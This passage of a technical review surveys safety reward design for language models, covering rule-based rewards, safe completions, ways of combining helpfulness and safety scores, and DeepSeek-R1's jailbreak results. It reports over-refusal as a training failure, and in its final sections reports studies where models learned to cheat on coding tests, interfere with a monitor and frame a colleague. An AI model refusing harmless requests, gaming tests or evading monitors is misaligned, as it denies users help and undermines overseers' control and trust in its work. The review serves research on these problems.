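The main experiment compared three policies about the size of GPT-4. One trained only on helpfulness data. Another also used human safety data, for which experienced labellers rated four answers to each safety-relevant prompt from 1 to 7. The third used rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which policy had written them:

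| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both are high. The policy trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of harmless requests. With rule-based rewards, the policy refused only 3% of harmless requests but gave a few unsafe answers.

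The rule-trained policy's F1 score is 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only policy's, a gap that could be chance given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Most of the difference in safety doesn't show up in the F1 score, however. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, and the standard errors imply that the safety column also counts answers to harmless prompts. On that basis, the percentages correspond to about 21 unsafe answers from the helpfulness-only policy and 9 from the rule-trained one. If all of these were replies to the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the failure rates on those prompts were roughly 30% and 13%.

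A larger test supports this reading. It used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's grader rated 69.3% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the rule-trained policy and 99.8% for the policy trained with human safety data. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, gave 85.7%, 95.2% and 98.8%, respectively. The Llama Guard 2 results are stronger evidence because OpenAI's grader had also supplied the training reward.

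Rules clearly improved on no safety training, but human data produced the safest policy. The F1 score weights over-refusal and unsafe content about equally, so a developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals might prefer the human data. All three policies scored about the same on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

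The remaining experiments used a smaller policy. Training it on the ideal synthetic answers without the rule-based reward improved safety only moderately. Using the reward without those answers made it safe, but it refused harmless requests more often. Dropping the helpfulness score for safety-relevant prompts also raised over-refusal slightly, because the reward for those prompts then covered only what the propositions measured.

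Adding more requests that called for a hard refusal made the policy safer but also more prone to over-refusal. Soft refusals had a poor style until Mu and colleagues raised the number of requests calling for them to match the number of harmless requests. This change didn't affect the other safety results.

Rules could also correct a biased reward model. When the researchers added them to the one trained on human safety data, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points. When they cut the human data to 518 answers, the number labelled for the rules, the resulting policy did worse than the one trained with rules. This is only a rough comparison of how much labelling each method needs, because different groups of people did the labelling for each.

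### What rules make harder to exploit

Rule-based rewards helped most clearly against over-refusal, a form of reward hacking. In the first run with human safety data, the policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. The labellers had rated many good refusals of unsafe requests but few bad refusals of harmless ones, so the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers had to add refusals as bad examples and train again. The 84.7% in the table comes from this corrected version.

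With a rule-based reward, if the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls, however rare such examples were in any dataset. This correction relies on an automatic classifier to decide which requests are harmless. People agreed with the classifier on 85% of the requests it marked for a normal answer. For some of the other 15%, the policy may have lost reward for a justified refusal.

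Hard refusals also leave little room for reward hacking. Of the 15 propositions that apply to them, 12 describe things that must be absent, such as threats, advice and extra content. Once an answer has apologised and declined, nearly any addition lowers its reward. The rules constrain a normal answer much less, and most of its score still comes from the helpfulness model, so that model's mistakes carry over. Because the two scores are added, a high enough helpfulness score can also outweigh any rule.

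Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules suit behaviour people can define explicitly, and would be harder to write for something like the quality of an essay. They also warn that replacing human judgement with a model's reduces oversight and may amplify the model's biases.

### Grader errors and missing rules

The 2024 experiments didn't track whether policies learned to exploit the grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tracked this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter policy and medical and science questions instead of safety ones. Each question had its own list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a grader marked as met.

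One policy was trained with GPT-4o mini as the grader, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Every 25 training steps, the panel checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a grader that agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. OpenAI's largest grader was about as accurate as this one, though on different tasks, so a policy trained against it could probably still exploit some errors.

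Thirty-six percent of the errors came from criteria with several parts, where the grader gave credit although the answer met only some of the parts. OpenAI's propositions mostly test one thing at a time, which should prevent many such mistakes. The weaker grader failed about seven times as often as the stronger one. But the two failed in much the same ways, so an ensemble of graders might not help much.

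Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria in its rubric. In the medical run with the better grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. OpenAI's rules for hard refusals put more emphasis on avoiding faults than on including content, which may make them safer to optimise.

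*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on the same ones every time. Dropping 30% to 50% of them worked best. This makes the written criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Sparrow's developers had run into the same problem with safety rules. When they asked people to provoke any kind of harmful statement, at least 19 of the 566 dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, all of them misinformation or dangerous information. Some harms also appear only across many answers. A chatbot can follow a rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues found that the average bias score on one test of social bias rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training,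 where 0 means no bias.

### From refusals to safe completions

Under the 2024 rules, the model could only refuse or comply, which works poorly when a request could be innocent or dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example with o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse unsafe requests. The model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

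For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the target from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer. The new reward is a product:

> reward = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the safety policy, 0 for a serious violation and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, measures how well an answer helps the user, either directly, by doing what they asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

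Suppose full instructions for something dangerous have h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards, h × s, are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. A safety score of 0 makes the reward 0, however helpful the answer is. But an answer with a minor violation can still earn more than either refusal. For example, h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 give a reward of 0.72.

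The change reverses an earlier rule. In 2024, an ideal hard refusal contained only the apology and the statement of inability, but now the extra content earns the reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match, so that it allows general information and prohibits only details that would make a crime materially easier. The model should still refuse if the user states a harmful intention.

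Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to o4-mini that were identical except that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the answers.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious ones. Unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly more common but were probably less severe. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

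Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained on safe completions was half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point. Part of that gain follows from the scale, which gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice and 3 for useful alternatives. A policy trained to add advice and alternatives will score higher almost by definition.

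Human judgements are better evidence that users benefit. Yuan and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
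| Released models | Safe completions (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe also fell by a third, so the large improvement in helpfulness didn't make the model less safe. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the reward, because the model trained on safe completions also learned from different example answers.

OpenAI still uses the approach. The October 2026 system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* has a section on safe completions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

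The product of the two scores is still a proxy. A policy could exploit the indirect route to a high h by attaching the same generic advice to every refusal, much as the policies at Scale AI learned to add whatever their rubrics rewarded. Yuan and colleagues do not report training progressively harder against the two scores and checking the answers with an independent judge.

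## Ways of combining helpfulness and safety scores

A developer who has one score for helpfulness and another for safety still has to turn them into a single reward. The simplest way is to add them, but then a very high score on one can pay for a bad score on the other. Suppose a policy can answer a request in three ways. The scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
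| Thorough but harmful | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Useful and safe | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Refusal | −4 | 3 | −1 |

The harmful answer outscores the safe one 4 to 3. As in the Safe RLHF example, only a middle range of weights on harmlessness (here about 1.3 to 3.7) puts the useful, safe answer first. But the helpfulness score has no upper limit, and reward hacking tends to inflate it. If the harmful answer's helpfulness score rises to 15, no weight puts the useful, safe answer first.

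Safe RLHF adjusts the relative weight of the helpfulness and safety scores during training, while OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies the two scores together. Yuan and colleagues asked people to judge answers on both safety and helpfulness, and those people preferred safe completions to answers from refusal-trained models. Other developers and researchers have used simple weights and modified the scores themselves.

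### Llama 2: a switch between two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, describes a reward that switches between a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model. To train the two reward models, Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons, some for each goal.

Meta gives two reasons for the split. Annotators need different instructions for each goal, since detailed directions for making a bomb could count as helpful. The goals also conflict, so a single reward model would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as pick the better answer. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that people preferred:

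| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one answer "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one answer "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model did best on its own goal, but the figures don't include a single model trained equally for both. The helpfulness model had also trained on some of the safety data, and it came within two points of the safety model on safety. So accuracy alone is a fairly weak reason to use two models. A stronger reason is that separate scores let the developer decide which goal comes first on a given prompt.

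Meta used that freedom in the reward for PPO. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the combined reward is

> the safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
>
> the helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then converts the result back to an unlimited scale, standardises it so that it balances properly with the KL penalty, and subtracts the penalty. On the unlimited scale, 0.15 corresponds to −1.73. The three answers would get these rewards before standardising:

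| Answer | Ordinary prompt | Risky prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough but harmful | −2 | −2 |
| Useful and safe | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | −4 | 3 |

With the switch, the harmful answer's helpfulness score of 6 no longer counts. On a risky prompt, though, helpfulness is ignored for every answer and the refusal wins, which encourages over-refusal. On an ordinary prompt, the harmful answer still beats the refusal, because the harmful answer is judged by its safety score of −2 and the refusal by its helpfulness score of −4.

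Near the threshold, a small change in the harmlessness score can also change the reward sharply. If the harmful answer scored −1.5 for harmlessness instead of −2, it would clear the threshold and receive the full helpfulness score of 6 on an ordinary prompt. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, so the method depends heavily on tagging the right prompts.

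Meta checked for reward hacking in two ways. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched their ratings well. A more general reward model, trained on public data, also showed no sign that the scores were rising without real improvement. Meta suspects that regular retraining helped, since annotators supplied new comparisons every week and the chat model went through five rounds of RLHF.

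These checks test the training process as a whole. Meta doesn't report a run that uses a plain sum of the two scores instead of the switch, so the results can't show whether the switch reduced reward hacking or improved the balance between helpfulness and safety.

### A transform that makes addition work like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each score before adding it. They derive the transform from a definition of a good answer, namely one that people would prefer to some reference answer. If the reference answer scores r_ref, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that an answer is good:

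> P(good) = σ(r − r_ref)

Ideally, the trained policy would write what the starting policy writes when its answer happens to be good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

> π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient 1 is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(reward). The two policies are the same if exp(reward) equals P(good), so the reward should be

> u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref)

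A different KL coefficient only makes the preference for good answers stronger or weaker, and the same transform applies.

The step to two goals is short. The policy should now write answers that are both helpful and harmless. If the two judgements of a given answer are independent, the chance that it passes both is the product of the separate chances. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the reward becomes

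> u = log σ(r_help − ref_help) + log σ(r_harmless − ref_harmless)

Adding the transformed scores therefore works like a logical "and". With both references at 0, the three answers come out as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness term | Harmlessness term | Total | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but harmful | −0.00 | −2.13 | −2.13 | 12% |
| Useful and safe | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 67% |
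| Refusal | −4.02 | −0.05 | −4.07 | 2% |

The useful, safe answer now wins, scoring −0.40 against the harmful answer's −2.13. Below the reference, the transformed score falls almost as fast as the raw one. Above it, the transformed score soon levels off, and raising helpfulness from the reference to infinity adds only 0.69. Raising the harmful answer's helpfulness score from 6 to 15 would therefore add almost nothing.

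Flattening should also discourage reward hacking. If people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, although a reward model can hardly tell such answers apart. With the transform, the factor is 1.01.

However, the "and" treats both goals alike, so the refusal gets the lowest total because it is so unhelpful. A developer who prefers a refusal to a harmful answer can lower the reference for helpfulness. With that reference at −3, the totals are −0.21 for the useful, safe answer, −1.36 for the refusal and −2.13 for the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues explain that the references act as weights. A lower reference makes a score flatten sooner, and training then concentrates on the other goal.

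The independence assumption requires only that the two judgements of any one answer be unrelated, so helpfulness and harmlessness may still conflict across answers. The assumption could fail if, for example, the people who find a frank medical answer useful are also the ones who see no harm in it. If an answer has an 80% chance of meeting each goal, independence implies a 64% chance of meeting both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. At 50% each, the range is much wider, from 0% to 50%.

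### Choosing the reference

Preference comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point, so a fixed minimum reward means little until someone calibrates the scale, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. Setting the minimum relative to a baseline policy's reward avoids this problem because any offset cancels.

Wang and colleagues' reference works in the same way because it comes from answers to the same prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy and trained a predictor of the 85th percentile of their scores, a good but achievable score.

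The reference was essential. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than using the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, since it only moves the zero point.

### Tests of the transform

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 with PPO against reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The human comparisons came from Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

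The first experiments trained policies for one goal at a time. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting policy, measured with both a larger reward model and PaLM 2. Policies trained on raw scores again learned to write lists, which ensembles had failed to prevent in Google's earlier experiments. Policies trained for harmlessness repeatedly told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transform substantially reduced both patterns, which is direct evidence that it limits reward hacking.

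An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed scores had a higher win rate than a weighted sum of raw scores with the best of nine weightings, both under PPO and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers.

It was already ahead when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point and had little opportunity for reward hacking, so part of its advantage probably came from better balance. As the policies moved further, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened, so the experiment gives evidence on both balance and reward hacking. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and may have missed errors it shared with them. PPO also used only prompts from the helpfulness data, not those collected for harmlessness.

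A later test with a single reward was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, judged the results. The win rates are against the starting policy on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and are adjusted for length:

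| Reward for PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid transform | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM (averaged reward models) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Plain sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the policy. The log-sigmoid transform prevented most of the damage, but the win rate still fell during training while the reward rose. WARM did better on AlpacaEval, and Fu and colleagues' own method, a plain sigmoid of r − r_ref, did best on both tests.

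The plain sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, while the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so it can produce very large penalties. Fu and colleagues argue that extreme rewards destabilize PPO's value function. As evidence, they found that their method helped less under GRPO, which has no value function. Some of the benefit of reshaping a reward may therefore come from steadier training.

Adding plain sigmoid scores, however, does not require an answer to be both helpful and safe. An answer sure to be helpful and sure to be harmful would score 1 + 0 = 1, the same as an answer with an even chance of meeting each goal (0.5 + 0.5). Fu and colleagues tested reward hacking with one reward and did not look at how to combine several.

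### Capping each score where it stops tracking quality

The log-sigmoid flattens scores above a reference value that the developer picks in advance. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead measure the point at which a higher score no longer indicates a better answer, and hold the score there.

Moskovitz and colleagues ran their experiments on everyday conversation rather than safety. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the words and phrasing of the human original. The other checked whether the line had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information. They evaluated the results with the average of six other automatic measures instead of human judgements.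 Three measured overlap with the original line and three measured variety. They chose these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, and they don't claim that the average reflects what people prefer.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. With each reward, the quality measure rose and then fell, and they call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. They then plotted quality against both rewards together and fitted a smooth surface to the results. The surface's highest point was at different reward values from the two proxy points.

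Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. A policy trained only to match the original wording will often match its intent too, so the peak for one reward partly reflects changes in the other. But the study used only one pair of rewards and never varied their correlation. The peaks could also shift because the best level of one reward depends on the level of the other. Either way, a cap that suits a helpfulness score on its own may be wrong once a developer adds a safety score. In the study, targets taken from the surface led to better policies than the separate peaks did, which is a reason to measure the points together.

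With the points in hand, the most successful method solves

> minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to average METEOR = 0.23 and average intent score = 0.48

Each reward is weighted by its own Lagrange multiplier, which Safe RLHF also uses to enforce a limit on harm. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls once the reward overshoots. If the weight turns negative, training pushes the reward back down. The policy otherwise stays as close as possible to its starting point.

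This method had the highest quality, averaged over five runs. A variant that only required each reward to reach its target came a close second. Its weights could not turn negative, and the intent score drifted past the target. Maximising both rewards up to their caps did worse, probably because training was less stable. Ordinary PPO with fixed weights also did worse, although its weights were the best from ten trial runs, as many as the capped methods used to find their targets. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained three times as long, the capped policy held its quality better than the one with fixed weights.

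The targets have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high let the policy overoptimise. To avoid many runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the targets within a single run, by training the policy to one pair, measuring quality, and using the result to choose the next pair. This took twice as many steps as an ordinary run but far fewer than ten runs would. The policy did well, though the search sometimes settled on local optima.

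Every version of capping needs some measure of true quality. For a chatbot, developers must pause training to collect human ratings, which they could also use to decide when to stop training. Capping still has an advantage over early stopping when there are several rewards, because each reward can stop rising at a different point.

Like the limit in Safe RLHF, the caps apply only to averages. Dai and colleagues, whose method penalises unfamiliar words, object that a cap does not depend on where the reward model is reliable. A cap can keep a policy near its starting point even when better answers lie well within the range of the reward model's training data.

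Moskovitz and colleagues tested capping rewards as a guard against reward hacking, but used no learned preference model or human judges. Fu and colleagues add some support from a more realistic setting, where lowering the cap on a learned reward model's reward reduced reward hacking. Neither experiment covers the balance between helpfulness and safety. Capping the safety score might stop training from raising it once the only way to do so is to refuse more, but this needs testing.

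### Adding rewards under GRPO

The training algorithm can change how much each score in a sum counts. The usual version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that when developers add several rewards together, the one that varies most dominates the result, which makes reward hacking more likely. If helpfulness scores in a group have a standard deviation of 3 and safety scores have one of 0.3, safety has about a tenth as much influence on the update, even if both have the same weight.

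Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found, in *GDPO*, that GRPO can give an answer the same advantage whether it meets one goal or two. For example, two answers might each get one point for every goal they meet. If the first answer meets neither goal and the second meets one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer meets both goals.

Both papers propose standardising each reward separately before adding them. In Liu and colleagues' version, the answer that meets both goals gets an advantage of 1.41, twice that for meeting one. This version trained models better than ordinary GRPO across tasks in tool use, maths and coding. *MO-GRPO* reports that its version avoided reward hacking in translation and instruction following. Neither paper's experiments combined helpfulness with safety. Combining them this way could exaggerate trivial differences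 in safety, because when all the answers in a group are almost equally safe, their safety scores are divided by a tiny standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights often fail when one reward is much easier to earn than another. The model pursued the easy reward almost regardless of the weights. A stricter rule worked better:

> pay the easier reward only if the harder reward is at least t

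This rule resembles the switch in Llama 2, and a developer could use it to reward helpfulness only when an answer is safe enough. But safety is often the easier reward, because a policy can earn it by refusing. In that case, applying the rule literally would reward safety only when an answer is also helpful, and a justified refusal could receive no reward.

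## Safety rewards in large-scale training: DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's coding experiments

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided having to combine helpfulness and safety scores by never giving both to the same answer. It trained its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1, with a safety reward on some prompts and a helpfulness reward on others. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January and expanded for *Nature* that September, describes the rewards in detail. The paper's safety results, and later experiments at Anthropic, bear on whether a safety reward protects against harm on prompts unlike those used in training.

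### Separate rewards for separate prompts

DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. In the last one, the reward was

> reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

For maths, coding and logic problems, fixed rules set the reasoning reward by checking whether the final answer matched a reference or the program passed its tests. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these problems because it had found that policies exploit such models in long training runs and that retraining them takes substantial resources. Creative writing and factual explanations cannot be checked this way, so their reward combined a learned model's score with a term for correct format. The language reward was the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language, and it was added because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese.

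DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Averaging over random orders reduces the effect of any bias toward the first answer, but not of V3's other biases. To counter a likely length bias, DeepSeek also made sure that the winning and losing answers had similar lengths across the dataset.

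DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines. The model scored each answer individually rather than comparing pairs. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scored the reasoning, because harmful material can appear there too.

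DeepSeek put every general prompt in either a helpfulness set or a safety set and scored the answer with only the matching reward model. Llama 2 switched between reward models in a similar way, but it also checked the safety score on ordinary prompts. DeepSeek's scheme doesn't require tuning a weight between the two goals, and helpfulness can't offset harm in an answer to a safety prompt. But the scheme doesn't penalize answers to helpfulness prompts for being harmful, or bare refusals of safety prompts for being unhelpful.

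### A limit of 400 steps

DeepSeek saw the policy exploit the helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the reward model was meant to measure helpfulness, not programming skill. Some of the decline could have come from training on other kinds of prompts.

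To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used the learned rewards only briefly. It added the general prompts and their reward models only for the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier reinforcement learning stage, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions of all kinds.

Stopping early protected DeepSeek-R1 against reward hacking in a way the KL penalty could not. The penalty's coefficient in the earlier stage was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The last stage kept most of these settings. A penalty on distance from a recent copy of the policy slows its drift but doesn't limit how far it eventually drifts.

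The finished model did not show the decline in coding. Over the whole last stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain deserves some suspicion because V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's own judging instructions, so the policy was in effect trained for the test. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, are better evidence. R1 shared first place there in late January 2025 after an adjustment for length and formatting.

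DeepSeek reports exploitation only of the helpfulness reward, but the 400-step limit it set as a precaution also shortened training on the safety reward.

### Safe answers to direct questions

DeepSeek tested R1 with 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm. It then combined the questions with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection, and agreed with people on more than 95% of a sample. The filter in this table is a separate system that DeepSeek runs on its own service:

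| Model | Unsafe, direct | Rejected, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

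On direct questions, R1 alone was about as safe as GPT-4o, and it rarely rejected a question outright. Under jailbreaks, its share of unsafe answers more than tripled to 85.9%, compared with 36.4% for V3, which was built from the same pretrained model. V3 is a fairer comparison than other companies' models, because their results include any filters those companies run.

R1's safety carried over to other languages much better than it held up against jailbreaks. All the reinforcement learning prompts were in Chinese or English, but DeepSeek translated its safety test into 50 languages. It gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. R1 alone earned 74.2% of the possible points. The same formula gives about 73.7% for the original Chinese and English questions, and about 13.7% for questions wrapped in a jailbreak.

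Scoring the reasoning during training didn't keep harmful content out of it either. On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 alone scored 35.0% when the judge could see its reasoning and 58.0% when the judge saw only the final answer. DeepSeek attributes much of the weak result to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. R1 alone averaged 85.9% across six public tests, and V3 alone averaged 91.5%.

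We can't tell from these results how much the safety reward contributed. DeepSeek compared R1's successive versions on knowledge, maths, coding and chat but not on safety, so the comparison doesn't show whether R1 became safer during the 400 steps. It is also unclear why R1 was so much weaker than V3 against jailbreaks. The long training on reasoning problems, the short safety training and the differences in example data could all have contributed.

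The filter accounted for most of the improvement against jailbreaks. It looks for suspicious keywords in the user's message and sends any matching conversation to V3, which checks it against written safety standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without such a filter should expect the safety results in the first row of the table. DeepSeek recommends that other companies add their own filter.

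### Cheating on code and wider misbehaviour

DeepSeek trusted rule-checked rewards because a policy can't earn them with answers that only look good. But a policy can learn to write programs that pass their tests without solving the problem, which is reward hacking even though the reward involves no learned model. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how such cheating affects the rest of a model's behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

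Anthropic's researchers began with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks used for Anthropic's real models, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it then misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding rewards. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training rewarded only the cheating, not the wider misbehaviour. Training on the invented documents alone had not caused the wider misbehaviour.

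Anthropic also gave such a model RLHF safety training. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic ones, where a model takes actions with tools over many steps, so chat tests alone would have missed the problem. Ordinary safety training consists largely of chat requests, and the model improved on the kind of prompt the training covered.

### A reproduction with open models

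Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and training tasks, which outsiders can't inspect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated them at the UK AI Security Institute with four publicly available models: two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two OpenAI GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

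In one version, the team described ways to cheat in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat with most of the KL coefficients the team tried. In another version, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents and did not mention cheating in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not. A third version combined the documents with the first version's prompt.

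Cheating was therefore easy to reproduce, but the wider misbehaviour was not consistent. The table shows how often some of the more misaligned models misbehaved. The overall score averages six tests, including the four shown:

| Model and source of knowledge | Overall | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
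| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, both | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

Results differed widely between tests, which the overall score doesn't show. In its first run, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave few bad answers to questions, yet it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The last row is the closest parallel to Anthropic's result, though a loose one, because Anthropic added safety training after the cheating and Golechha and colleagues did not. GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's own post-training. It gave no misaligned answers on either set of questions, but it still interfered with a monitor in 14% of cases.

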